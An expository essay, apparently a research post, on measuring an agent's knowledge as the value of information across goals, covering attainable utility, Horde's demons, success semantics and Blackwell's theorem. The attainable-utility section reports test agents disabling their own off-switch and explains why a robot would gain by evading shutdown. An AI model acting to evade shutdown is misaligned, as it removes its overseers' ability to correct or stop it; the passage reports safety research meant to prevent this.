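A defender of the account could point out that we are supposed to run the couriers in many environments, and the ore might matter in some of them. Suppose a toll-keeper closes both roads to anyone who can't name the hill that holds the ore. Alice answers correctly and gets through, while her double has to guess and gets through half the time. If one clear morning in a hundred is like this, Alice's average is still 1, but her double's falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

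This works, and one could invent such a toll-keeper for almost any fact and almost any goal. But the toll-keeper is a way of asking Alice a question and giving her a reason to answer it. The original definition refers to the environments an agent is likely to meet, and Alice is unlikely to meet anyone like this. If we include unlikely environments, her score depends mostly on which ones we invent and how often they come up, and little on what she cares about.

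The difference between the couriers is easier to see in a model that the commenter johnswentworth proposed beneath Flint's post. In this model, an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, and ignorance constrains its choices because it has to do the same thing in any two states it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike, unless someone gives him a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind. Alice's double likewise has to do the same thing whether the ore is in the east hill or the west. Alice could act differently in each case, so she has more policies to choose from, but she has no reason to use the extra ones because none of them delivers more parcels.

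One reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* ran into the same difficulty while trying to repair the definition. The reader proposed that a map contains knowledge for a helmsman if we could get him to use it without changing much about him or the map. This covers a map he has left on shore, since we would only have to bring it aboard. But if he is on the other side of the world and wants to sail somewhere that is not on the map, we would have to change where he wants to go to get him to use it, and the reader left the definition unfinished.

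## Knowledge as average success over a range of goals

The 2022 comment on *ELK Thought Dump* suggests imagining the helmsman with each of many different destinations: "You might add some sort of distribution over goals (sort of like Attainable Utility)".

The own-preferences definition already assigned Alice one outside goal, Bob's, when comparing her with him. The comment replaces Bob's goal with a weighted set of goals. The obvious way to use the weights is to take an average, as some research on attainable utility does.

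### Attainable utility as a safety device

The term comes from Alex Turner's research on machines that do unintended damage. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure an agent's attainable utility for a goal by the greatest total reward it could expect from pursuing that goal, with later rewards counting for slightly less than earlier ones. The agent doesn't need to have the goal. At the depot, Alice has a high attainable utility for reaching the town by noon and a low one for reaching the sea by noon, even if she wants to go to neither.

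Turner and his co-authors were worried about designers who leave something out. Someone who rewards a robot for fetching boxes may forget to mention the vase that stands in its way. Listing everything the robot shouldn't break is hopeless, so they give it a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |attainable utility after the action − attainable utility after doing nothing|

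adjusted reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty / (sum of attainable utilities after doing nothing)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change matters, not its direction. The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the robot more cautious. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are polishing the vase and reaching the window, with attainable utilities of 0.8 and 0.7 if the robot does nothing. If the robot smashes the vase on its way to the box, it can no longer polish the vase but ends up closer to the window, so the utilities become 0 and 0.8. The penalty is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.6, and with λ at 0.5 the robot loses 0.3 from a reward of 1.

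Turner and colleagues penalise increases in attainable utility as well as decreases, which is why the robot is penalised for getting closer to the window. They include increases because a robot might expect its owners to switch it off. It could achieve nothing once off, so evading the switch would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal, and a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage it from doing so.

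Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated worlds, where an agent could, for example, wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. An ordinary learning agent did all three. An agent that planned ahead with the penalty avoided the damage in all five worlds, although the auxiliary goals were random and nobody had told it what counted as damage. A simpler version without planning still disabled the switch. As few as five random goals could be enough to keep an agent careful. They took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a much more complicated game in which patterns of cells grow and die. A single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration of the game,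 was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects.

Knowledge may be harder than damage to measure by sampling goals. A broken vase hinders every goal that involves the vase, and a broken machine hinders every goal that involves making something with it, but failing to notice some red streams hinders very few goals. If we picked five goals from the everyday business of Alice's town, the location of the ore could easily be irrelevant to all of them.

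### From opportunity to information

Turner (2019) went on to define power formally in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. In a later talk, Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) explained power as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This fails as a measure of knowledge, but it is closer to the suggestion about knowledge than the penalty is, because it takes an average and counts greater ability as more power.

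Suppose we give Alice and her double the goal of reaching the ore by nightfall, when each has time to climb only one hill. The ore is in the east hill, so the best either can do is walk east. The double has no reason to choose east over west, but she can walk east, so her attainable utility is 1, the same as Alice's. Ordinary attainable utility measures opportunity, and the two women have the same opportunities.

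TurnTrout ran into the same problem when defining power. If a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you, there is probably some bizarre sequence of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. The best policy for almost any goal therefore begins with those twitches, so if power is the average of what the best policies achieve, you are still very powerful. Rob Miles, in the audience, asked about a person shut in a box who thinks of a good way out. If the plan was available all along, the person seems to have had the power that comes from using it even before thinking of it. TurnTrout agreed that this was the big problem with defining power by the best possible policy. Knowledge can't be measured this way, because someone who works out how to escape has learned something, and the measure should go up.

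The fix is to restrict each agent to the policies its information allows, as in the previous section's model. The double then can't follow the policy "Go to the hill with the ore". She can only go east, go west, or toss a coin, regardless of where the ore is. Each of these succeeds half the time, so her score is 0.5, while Alice's is 1. The calculation must average over both possible locations of the ore, weighted by their original probabilities, even though the ore is in the east. Otherwise a double who happened to go east would score as well as someone who knew where the ore was.

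An agent's success also depends on its resources. Suppose Bob has no idea where the ore is but owns a horse and can visit both hills before dark. He is certain to reach the ore, just as Alice is, so measuring success alone would credit him with her knowledge. We can avoid this by subtracting the success an agent could achieve without its information. For Bob that is also 1, so his score is zero. But if Alice borrows the horse, her memory of the streams no longer makes a difference, and her score is zero too. To compare what people know, we therefore have to imagine that they both have the horse or that neither does.

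### The formula

With these changes, the one-sentence suggestion becomes:

knowledge = average over goals of (best expected utility with the information − best expected utility without it)

This formula is a reconstruction, and other versions would fit the sentence equally well. Decision theorists call the term in brackets the value of information. "Best" means best among the policies the information allows, and the average uses the distribution's weights. We also need to put all the utilities on a common scale, say from 0 to 1, because multiplying a utility function by a thousand would not change its ranking of policies but would make it dominate the average. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by a total for much the same reason.

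With policies restricted in this way, the result can't be negative. An agent with a piece of information can always follow a policy that ignores it, so its best policy is at least as good as the best one available without the information.

Suppose there are only two goals, the parcel goal with weight 1 − w and the ore goal with weight w. An agent scores 1 on the parcel goal if it chooses the open road and 0 otherwise. It scores 1 on the ore goal if it goes to the right hill and 0 otherwise. Without any information, it scores 0.5 on average at either goal.

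On any given morning, Alice and her double know the same amount about the roads, so they gain equally on the parcel goal. On the ore goal, Alice gains 0.5 and the double gains nothing. Alice's lead is therefore w × 0.5, which is positive as long as the ore goal has any weight. The suggestion was meant to produce this lead. If w is 0, the measure reduces to the own-preferences account and the lead disappears.

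The weight matters much more when each agent knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the double can see the roads on a clear morning, while Alice, on a foggy one, has only the farmer's report, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The average success of each is:

double = (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.5 = 1 − w/2

Alice = (1 − w) × 0.8 + w × 1 = 0.8 + 0.2w

To get their knowledge we subtract 0.5 from both, which doesn't change who is ahead. They are level when 1 − w/2 = 0.8 + 0.2w, which gives 0.7w = 0.2, so w is 2/7, or about 0.29.

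| Weight on the ore goal | Double on a clear morning | Alice in the fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2/7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

So Alice knows more than her double if the ore goal has more than two-sevenths of the weight, and less if it has less. Nothing about either woman, the roads or the hills determines the correct value of w. A distribution over goals ranks the agents on a Pareto frontier, but the ranking depends on the weights. A later section examines whether any choice of weights is better than the others.

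### Knowing one particular thing

Often the question is whether an agent knows a particular fact, such as whether someone has tampered with the vault's camera, rather than how much it knows overall. The formula can be adapted to this question, which removes some of the trouble with weights.

Let X be the fact. We compare the agent with one that is the same in every other respect but is ignorant of X, as the double is ignorant of the ore. For many goals, the same action is best whether or not X is true. Information about X is worth nothing to these goals, so they add zero to the average. What remains is the contribution of the goals that turn on X, meaning those for which someone sure of X would act differently from someone sure that X was false. The total is therefore:

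(combined weight of the goals that turn on X) × (average gain on those goals)

In the example, this is w × 0.5. The weight w reflects how much we happen to care about ore, and only the 0.5 depends on Alice, so we can drop w. Alice's gain is then 0.5 whether w is a half or a millionth. In general, an agent knows about X to the degree that it would do better than an ignorant agent at goals that depend on X.

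To get a percentage, we can divide Alice's gain by the gain of someone who is certain of X and right. That is also 0.5 here, so Alice scores 100 per cent. If the streams were misleading one time in five, she would reach the ore with probability 0.8. Her gain would then be 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, or 60 per cent.

Weights matter again, however, when several goals depend on the same fact. Suppose a mining company gains 1 by digging in the right hill, loses 9 by digging in the wrong one, and gets 0 by staying at home. With the unreliable streams, digging has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the company should stay at home, as it would with no information. The streams are therefore worth nothing for this goal, though certainty would be worth 1. Alice knows 60 per cent of what there is to know about the ore when measured by a casual prospector's goal, but none of it when measured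 by the more cautious mining company's. This is an instance of Weatherson's point that how good evidence must be depends on the stakes, except that the stakes here are those of the goals in the distribution rather than Alice's own.

At least one goal always depends on X, namely saying correctly whether X is true. This goal serves the same purpose as the toll-keeper in the previous section, but it changes what Alice wants instead of what she is likely to meet.

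If answering questions were the only kind of goal in the distribution, the averaging account would hardly differ from the information account. We would measure what Alice knows by how much better than chance she could answer a question, which is much the same as what Xu and colleagues measure with usable information, in different units. The accounts differ when a goal takes more than an answer. Getting to the shop in a broken car, for example, uses knowledge that the driver may be unable to put into words.

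### What the information allows and what the agent would do

The formula uses the best policy that the information allows, but Alice might not find that policy. In the earlier example of the encrypted survey, a mathematical policy exists that assigns the right hill to each possible file, so the formula gives Alice a gain of 0.5 even though she can't read the survey.

The alternative is to look at what this particular agent would achieve if it had each goal:

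knowledge = average over goals of (utility the agent would achieve with the information − utility it would achieve without it)

Alice would have to guess with or without the file, so her gain is now zero. Unlike the ideal version, this version of the measure can be negative. The confused Alice, who takes red streams as a sign that the ore is in the other hill, always goes to the wrong hill and scores 0. Guessing would have given her 0.5, so her gain is −0.5. On the ideal version she would get the maximum score, because the best use of her memory is to go to whichever hill she thinks is empty.

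TurnTrout favours the second approach for power. It treats the person facing the soldiers as an algorithm that takes in a goal and a history of observations and produces a policy, then averages how well that algorithm does across goals. No human would come up with the right twitches, so the person has very little power. A commenter on the talk changed the penalty in the same way, so that a machine would consider how well it could itself expect to pursue various goals after an action, not how well a perfect maximiser in its place could.

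One listener, Ben Pace, objected that a great deal depends on what is "attainable", and said he didn't know how to define which solutions a human could find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history, or stopping its search after a certain time, but admitted he had no clean answer. Measuring knowledge raises the same difficulty. Suppose Alice doesn't know the answer to a sum at once but can work it out in a minute. If we give her a second, she fails, but if we give her an hour, she may also work out things nobody would say she knew at the start.

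The two versions can be seen as ends of a scale. At the ideal end, we allow every policy that is consistent with the information, and at the other, only the one the agent would really adopt for each goal. In between, we can allow whatever policies the agent could find with a given amount of time and computing power, as Xu and colleagues do with their set of predictors. The suggestion doesn't specify which point on the scale to use. Attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues define it, belongs at the ideal end, but the commenter wanted to add it to a definition that relies on trial runs, which belong at the other end.

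The ideal end has the same faults as mutual information. The practical end fits ordinary usage better, but under it other failings can count as ignorance. Suppose Alice is too afraid of heights to climb either hill. Her double is equally afraid, so both would fail, and the difference between them is again zero. The remedy is to include goals that require little beyond the knowledge itself, such as pointing at the east hill from the road, which Alice can do despite her fear.

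### The sunken map and the memory stick

The averaging account works better for Flint's sunken map, at least while the crew is alive. If the crew had wanted to anchor in a certain bay or avoid a certain reef, they would have done better with the map than without it.

In Flint's harder version, the ship is certain to sink in a storm that nobody on board expects. If the bay is two days away and the storm will strike tomorrow, the crew will never reach the bay, with or without the map, and the gain is zero. But the crew could still achieve goals that take less time. A sailor who wanted to say which side of the headland the reef was on could do so in a few seconds, and only someone who had seen the map would reliably get it right. In the last instant before the ship sinks, there is no time even for that. We would then have to imagine that there was no storm, as well as changing the crew's goals,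 so the account still requires us to choose environments in some cases.

Once the ship is on the seabed, it has no crew that we could imagine having other goals. We also can't ask how well the memory stick in the lifeless universe would pursue a goal, because a stick doesn't choose actions. Here the averaging account gives the same result as the definition it was meant to improve. We could instead imagine an engineer who finds the stick, and average over the engineer's possible goals. The stick would then score highly, but so might a tree trunk if we imagined a climate scientist studying it. For an object, the result depends on the imagined reader as well as on the goals, which is close to Steiner's view of the map.

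The account works best for Flint's robot vacuum cleaner. If the machine has built a model of human psychology, it would do much better than an ordinary vacuum cleaner at goals such as persuading its owner to leave a door open. It has no such goal, and the model may not affect its cleaning at all, but the owner is worried about what it could do with a different goal. If it had only stored videos and could do nothing but play them back, it would be no better at persuasion, and the practical version of the formula would support Flint's view that there was much less cause for alarm.

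### A robot with many goals it does not pursue

Eleven years before the comment, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues built a robot whose knowledge consisted of estimates about goals it was not pursuing (*Horde*, 2011). They started from the value function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A value function gives the total future reward that an agent can expect from each situation if it takes a certain action and then follows a certain policy. Normally the reward is the one the agent is trying to earn. Sutton and colleagues saw that the reward could be any quantity, and that each choice defines a different question about the world.

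To pose a question in their system, one specifies a policy, a reward for each step, a rule for when to stop and a final reward for the situation in which one stops. The answer is:

value = expected (sum of the rewards for each step until stopping + final reward)

Suppose a player wants to know how much longer a game will last. The reward is 1 for each move and the final reward is 0, so the value is the expected number of moves left, whoever wins. The question can end at a different time from the game. Sutton and colleagues mention the spouse of a runner in a race, who cares when the runner gets home for dinner but may not care when the race finishes.

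The system, called Horde, has many small learning programs, or "demons", each of which estimates the answer to one question. Prediction demons estimate what would happen under a fixed policy, or way of behaving. Control demons each learn how to achieve a goal by looking for the policy that would earn the most of their own reward. All the demons learn from the same stream of experience, whatever the robot is doing. They can do this through off-policy learning, which lets a demon learn about one policy while the robot follows another, using the moments when the robot does what the demon's policy would have done.

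In one experiment, the robot spun on the spot for 100,000 time steps, choosing at random between turning left, turning right and stopping. Meanwhile, eight control demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor, such as the magnetometer or one of the proximity sensors. The researchers occasionally paused the learning and let each demon control the robot in turn to measure how well that demon performed. All eight learned to perform almost as well as possible. A demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight goals at once took only four times as long as learning one.

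In another experiment, the robot wandered at random round a pen for about eight and a half hours, with a bright light on one side. The researchers then put it in the middle, facing away from the light, and gave control to a demon whose goal was to maximise the front light sensor's reading. The robot typically turned round at once and drove to the light. Over seven pairs of runs, its light readings were much higher than when it moved at random for the same time.

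This comes close to measuring knowledge with the practical version of the formula, for a single goal. The robot had not been looking for the light, just as Alice was not looking for ore, and when it acquired the goal it did much better than an uninformed robot. The comparison probably overstates the robot's knowledge, because the uninformed robot moved at random when it could have done better by turning slowly on the spot until the light came into view. A fair test would subtract the success of a sensible search like this.

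Sutton and colleagues instead count an estimate as knowledge to the extent that it matches the true value, and they do not average over goals. A control demon's estimate is in effect an estimate of attainable utility. If the robot is shut in a dark cupboard, the attainable utility of finding light is close to zero. If the demon's estimate is also close to zero, it is accurate, and on their view the robot knows its situation well. On the averaging account, that accuracy counts only if it would help the robot with some goal, such as deciding whether a search was worth using up its battery.

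They also say little about how a robot might use its many estimates, which they call an important limitation of their work. They ran thousands of demons at once on laptop computers, but *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) points out that no experiment had yet tested how well the system learns on that scale. It also notes that combining policies, sensors and time scales can easily produce millions of different questions. Questions that nobody asks are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to find out what a machine knows, since Horde has a demon for the light only because someone thought of giving it one.

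Later systems partly remove this restriction by making the goal an input. One value function takes a situation and a goal and estimates how well the agent could do, so there is no need for a separate demon for each goal. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares this to having an infinite horde of demons. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) tests whether such estimates carry over to new goals. In one experiment, reaching each of 150 pellets scattered around a space was a separate goal. After training on 30 of them, the system could accurately estimate values for the other 120, and the policies it derived from these estimates were about as good as those derived from the true values. However, the new goals differed from the old ones only in where the pellet was, whereas Alice would have to go from delivering parcels to looking for ore.

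## Knowledge as success whatever the goal

The averaging account requires someone to choose the goals and their weights, and that choice can determine which of two agents counts as knowing more. The every-goal account avoids this by counting one agent as knowing at least as much as another when its information would serve it at least as well as the other's, whatever it wanted. Philosophers have used the idea of success at any goal to explain what beliefs are about, and statisticians have used it to rank sources of information.

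### Actions that would satisfy any desire

In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), by Ramsey and Moore, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considers a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken just misses a meal. Ramsey suggests that we might call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. In general, an action would count as a belief that p if the action is useful exactly when p is true.

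Ramsey then sets this kind of belief aside and turns to beliefs that people express in words. He says that no single action always follows from such a belief, and that it may lead to no action except in particular circumstances. This fits Alice well. Her belief about the ore leads to no action because she doesn't want ore.

The chicken example assumes that the chicken has particular interests. If the chicken wanted to be ill, leaving poisonous caterpillars alone would not help it. In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte removed this assumption with a theory known as success semantics, which refers to any desire. As *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* restates it, a belief is true under the conditions that would be enough to fulfil any desire through the action that the belief and desire would together cause. If Alice wanted ore, she would go east because of her memory of the streams. If she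 wanted to avoid the miners, the same memory would lead her to go west. If she wanted to win a bet about the ore, she would bet on the east hill. All these actions succeed if the east hill holds the ore, so that is what she believes, even though she has none of these desires.

Robert Stalnaker had given a similar definition in *Inquiry* (1984), which Stanley discusses in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. On Stalnaker's definition, Alice believes the ore is in the east hill if she tends to choose actions that would probably satisfy her desires, "whatever they are", in a world where the ore is there and her other beliefs are true. Her other beliefs matter because she wouldn't reach the ore if she were wrong about which path led to the east hill.

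These definitions give a sensible result for the confused Alice, who takes red streams as a sign that the ore is in the other hill. If she wanted ore, she would go to the wrong hill, so by these definitions she falsely believes the ore is there. Mutual information and the ideal version of the averaging formula both gave her the highest possible score.

A common objection is that the definitions are circular. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, saying that someone desires an outcome if she tends to choose actions that would probably produce it if her beliefs were true. Someone who walks towards the east hill may want ore and believe it is there, or she may want to avoid ore and believe it is in the west. Both descriptions satisfy both definitions, and we could reinterpret the rest of her behaviour in the same way.

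Stalnaker replies by adding a condition about where beliefs come from. We believe something only if we are in a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only if it were true, and because it was true. Alice's memory comes from red streams, which come from the hill with the ore, so her belief is that the ore is in the east. This breaks the circle by bringing back the correlation with the world that the information account relies on, so success at any goal is now only one of the definition's two conditions.

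Whyte tries to break the circle by starting with desires, working out what some basic ones are for without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is roughly for whatever makes the desire go away and also makes the agent more likely to act the same way again. The second condition is necessary because, as *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out, a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food without encouraging anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

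But someone who wants real cherries, and can't tell them from imitation ones, may be satisfied by the imitations and go back for more. Whyte's simple test would imply that she wanted imitation cherries too. We could start instead with desires for sensations, such as the taste of cherries or relief from an itch, where this kind of mistake is less likely. Beliefs about the outside world would then be the states that help to satisfy these desires, and more complicated desires would build on those beliefs. Many more steps would be needed to explain a belief about ore, and *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) describes the problems of success semantics as unsolved.

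Stalnaker's theory also has trouble with mathematics. It treats two beliefs as the same if they are true in the same possible situations. Since every truth of arithmetic holds in all possible situations, anyone who believes that 0 = 0 believes all of them. Stanley adds that, on this theory, people know everything that follows from what they know, which is clearly false. Alice would know what her encrypted survey said, because its contents follow mathematically from the file and the public key. Stalnaker was aware of such examples but thought the case for the theory was strong enough to justify looking for another explanation.

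Another objection concerns beliefs that people hold only to some degree. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and accepts a bet that pays $500 if it is false and costs her nothing if it is true. Her action succeeds if the statement is false, so her half-belief in it seems to count as a belief in its opposite. Defenders of success semantics reply that the content of a partial belief is still what guarantees success. One way to develop this reply is to consider what Ida would do if she were sure of the statement. That may tell us what her half-belief is about, but not how strong it is. To compare Alice with someone whose evidence is better or worse than hers, we need to return to expected utility.

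### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out the comparison in papers published in 1951 and 1953. A source of information produces signals, and the probability of each signal depends on the state of the world. In the ore example, the states are "east" and "west", and the signals might be red streams on one side or the other. A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a utility for each action in each state. One source is at least as useful as another for a given problem if the best policy based on its signals has at least as high an expected utility as the best policy based on the other's.

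A source B is a garbling of a source A if we could produce B's signals from A's by a fixed procedure, which may involve chance but must not depend on the state in any other way. In symbols:

probability of signal b in a state = sum over A's signals a of (probability of a in that state × probability that the procedure turns a into b)

Suppose one guide names the right hill 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. Anyone who heard the first guide could imitate the second by reversing the answer one time in eight. The imitation would be right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, whichever hill held the ore. The second guide is therefore a garbling of the first.

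Blackwell's theorem says that A is at least as useful as B for every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain why one direction is easy to prove. If B is a garbling of A, someone who has A can use the garbling procedure to make an imitation B signal, then follow the best policy for B. In every state, the imitation signals have the same probabilities as the real ones, so this person does as well on average as someone who has B. There may be an even better way to use A, but B can't be better for any goal.

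The harder half is that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is strictly better than A for at least one goal. We can represent a source as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each signal in each state. The garblings of A form a convex region, because a mixture of two garblings is also a garbling. If B is outside this region, a flat surface can separate them, and the direction of the surface gives us a number for each combination of a state and a B signal. We adjust these numbers for the probability of each state and use them as utilities in a decision problem with one action for each B signal. Someone with B who takes the action that matches the signal does better than anyone can with A, because every policy for choosing these actions on the basis of A amounts to a garbling of A, and all the garblings are on the other side of the surface.

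This half makes the every-goal account much more practical. There are infinitely many goals, so nobody could check them one at a time. But we can find out whether one source is a garbling of another by checking whether a certain set of linear equations has a solution made up of probabilities. Rauh and colleagues note that this is computationally easy when there are finitely many states and signals.

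Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, use a third equivalent condition. The beliefs people hold after receiving a signal from the better source must be more spread out but have the same average. Someone who started with no idea gives the east hill a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 after hearing the 90 per cent guide, and 0.8 or 0.2 after hearing the 80 per cent guide. Both pairs average 0.5, but the first is more spread out.

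The theorem solves the original puzzle about Alice without weights. When she and her double know the same things about the roads, we can turn Alice's information into the double's by leaving out the streams. The double's information is therefore a garbling of Alice's, so Alice would do at least as well whatever they both wanted, and better if they wanted ore. The ideal version of the averaging account can't rank the double above Alice here, because a source that is at least as good for every goal has at least as high an average.

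### Pairs that the theorem leaves unranked

The drawback of the Blackwell order is that it leaves many pairs unranked. It doesn't rank Alice in the fog against her double on a clear morning, because neither woman could work out the other's information from her own. The averaging account put Alice ahead only if the ore goal had more than two-sevenths of the weight. In general, if two sources are unranked, each is better for some goal, so the averaging account can put either one ahead if we give enough weight to a goal it serves better.

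Under the every-goal account, two agents can be unrankable because of one trivial fact that only one of them knows. A geologist may know where all the minerals in the county are, but a child who knows what is in his own pocket would do better at the goal of guessing its contents. Most people would say that the geologist knows more, but that ranking fails on the every-goal account because the child does better at this one goal.

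Asking only about the ore does not always avoid this, because even a question with two possible answers can leave sources unranked. Suppose a steady guide names the right hill 80 per cent of the time. A hesitant guide says nothing half the time, regardless of where the ore is, and is right 90 per cent of the time when she speaks. A casual prospector who only wants to reach the ore succeeds with probability 0.8 by following the steady guide. With the hesitant guide, guessing when she is silent, the prospector succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

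A mining company gains 1 by digging in the right hill, loses 5 by digging in the wrong one and gets 0 by staying at home. On the steady guide's advice, digging has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the company stays at home and the advice is worth nothing. When the hesitant guide speaks, digging has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Since she speaks half the time, her advice is worth 0.2. The company should therefore hire the hesitant guide, although the prospector should hire the steady one. The every-goal account doesn't rank the guides by how much they know about the ore, and there seems to be little reason to require a ranking.

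Like mutual information, the Blackwell order ignores the effort it takes to use information. Decryption requires only the encrypted file as input, so the plain survey counts as a garbling of the encrypted one, and the encrypted file ranks as at least as useful for every goal. We could correct this by allowing only procedures the agent can carry out, as Xu and colleagues do for predictors. Alice could then use the public key to turn the plain survey into the encrypted one, but couldn't reverse the process, so the plain survey would rank higher.

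### More bits and less use

Ranking the remaining pairs by mutual information would never contradict the Blackwell order, because a garbling of a source never has more mutual information with the world than the source does. But Rauh and colleagues give an example showing that, for such pairs, mutual information can be a very poor guide to which source is more useful.

Suppose a piece of ground holds gold, copper or nothing. A prospector can look at one of two surveys, each of which gives a reading of "high" or "low". The cases, with the numbers from the example, are these:

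| What the ground holds | First survey | Second survey | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Low | 1/4 |
| Copper | Low | High | 1/4 |
| Nothing | High | Low | 1/8 |
| Copper | High | Low | 1/8 |
| Gold | High | High | 1/4 |

The prospector has to apply for either a copper licence or a gold licence. The utility is 1 if the licence matches what is in the ground and 0 otherwise, so the choice makes no difference if nothing is there.

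If the first survey reads low, the ground is equally likely to hold copper or nothing, so a copper licence has an expected utility of 1/2. If it reads high, the probability of gold is 1/2, so a gold licence also has an expected utility of 1/2. The prospector's expected utility with the first survey is therefore 1/2.

If the second survey reads low, the probability of copper is 1/4, and the prospector's best expected utility is also 1/4. If it reads high, copper and gold are equally likely, and either licence has an expected utility of 1/2. Each reading comes up half the time, so the expected utility with the second survey is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

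Yet the second survey has about 0.66 bits of mutual information with what is in the ground, and the first has about 0.31. Much of the second survey's information is about whether the ground is empty, which is irrelevant to the choice of licence. Someone who only wanted to guess whether the ground was empty would be right with probability 7/8 using the second survey, compared with 5/8 using the first, so neither survey is a garbling of the other.

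The two surveys are equally good for finding out whether the ground holds gold. Both always read high when there is gold, and both read high a third of the time when there isn't. The first survey reveals nothing else, because when there is no gold, its reading is unrelated to whether there is copper. The second survey is worse for choosing a licence, so it cannot reveal at least as much about the ground as the first, although these facts seem to imply that it does.

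The problem is that the second survey often reads high for copper as well as gold. It always reads high when there is gold, but it also does so two-thirds of the time when there is copper, compared with one-third for the first survey. A prospector who applies for a copper licence after a low reading therefore gets the copper twice as often with the first survey. Rauh and colleagues conclude from the paradox that it is hard to formalise what it means to "know more". If one source provides knowledge only about gold, and another provides at least as much knowledge about gold, we would expect the second to provide at least as much overall. The every-goal account violates this principle.

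Suppose an assistant takes a sample of the ground, checks only whether it contains gold, and replaces it with a random sample that matches in that respect. If we run the second survey on the replacement, its readings have exactly the same probabilities as the first survey's. Replacing samples this way can never increase mutual information, whatever the original probabilities of gold, copper and nothing. But here it makes the survey more useful to the prospector, because copper then gives fewer high readings. The replacement is not a garbling, because the assistant changes the sample before the survey rather than the reading afterwards.

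### Ways to rank more pairs

We can rank more pairs by requiring success only at certain kinds of goals. In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an order of this kind for monotone decision problems. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) describes these as problems in which both the states and the actions can be ordered, and higher actions are worth more in higher states. Deciding how many miners to hire is an example, because a larger crew is worth more when there is more ore. Economists have used Lehmann's order to study auctions and financial markets.

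Lehmann's order applies to sources whose higher signals are evidence of higher states. A garbling must add the same noise in every state, but Lehmann's order lets the noise vary by state, as long as it is more likely to produce high signals in low states than in high ones. Such noise can only weaken the connection between high signals and high states.

Suppose the ground is equally likely to hold no ore, a little or a lot. One test is never positive when there is no ore, positive half the time when there is a little, and always positive when there is a lot. A second test is the same except that it is positive half the time when there is no ore. The first test is better on Lehmann's order, so anyone deciding how many miners to hire should prefer it.

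But the first test isn't better for every goal. Consider a bet that pays 1 if there is no ore or a lot of it, and loses 2 if there is a little. Without a test, its expected utility is 1/3 − 2/3 + 1/3 = 0. After a positive result on the first test, the probability of a little ore is 1/3 and of a lot is 2/3, so the bet is still worth −2/3 + 2/3 = 0. It is also worth 0 after a negative result, so the first test is useless for this bet. After a positive result on the second test, the probabilities of none, a little and a lot are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the bet is worth 1/4 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/4. Anyone who takes it only after a positive result gains 1/6 on average. The second test's false positives help because they make a little ore less likely after a positive result.

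Few people would conclude from this bet that the second test reveals something about ore that the first doesn't. Lehmann's order gives us a principled way to ignore the bet, but it requires us to choose goals again. This is easier than choosing weights, since we only have to say which goals to include. However, Lehmann's order doesn't help when the possible answers have no natural order, and Cheng and Kim note that it agrees with Blackwell's order when there are only two states.

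Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, keep all the goals but relax what success at them requires. They let us treat some signals as more common than they are by multiplying the probability of each of A's signals by its own weight, which is the same in every state. If we could garble the result into B, then B is a weighted garbling of A.

We can pretend that the hesitant guide speaks 75 per cent of the time instead of 50 by giving her speech a weight of 1.5 and her silence a weight of 0.5. If we also toss a coin whenever she is silent, the resulting advice is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. This matches the steady guide, so the steady guide is a weighted garbling of the hesitant one. Any weights that achieve this match must include one of at least 1.5, and Kim and Obara call this number the size of the weighted garbling.

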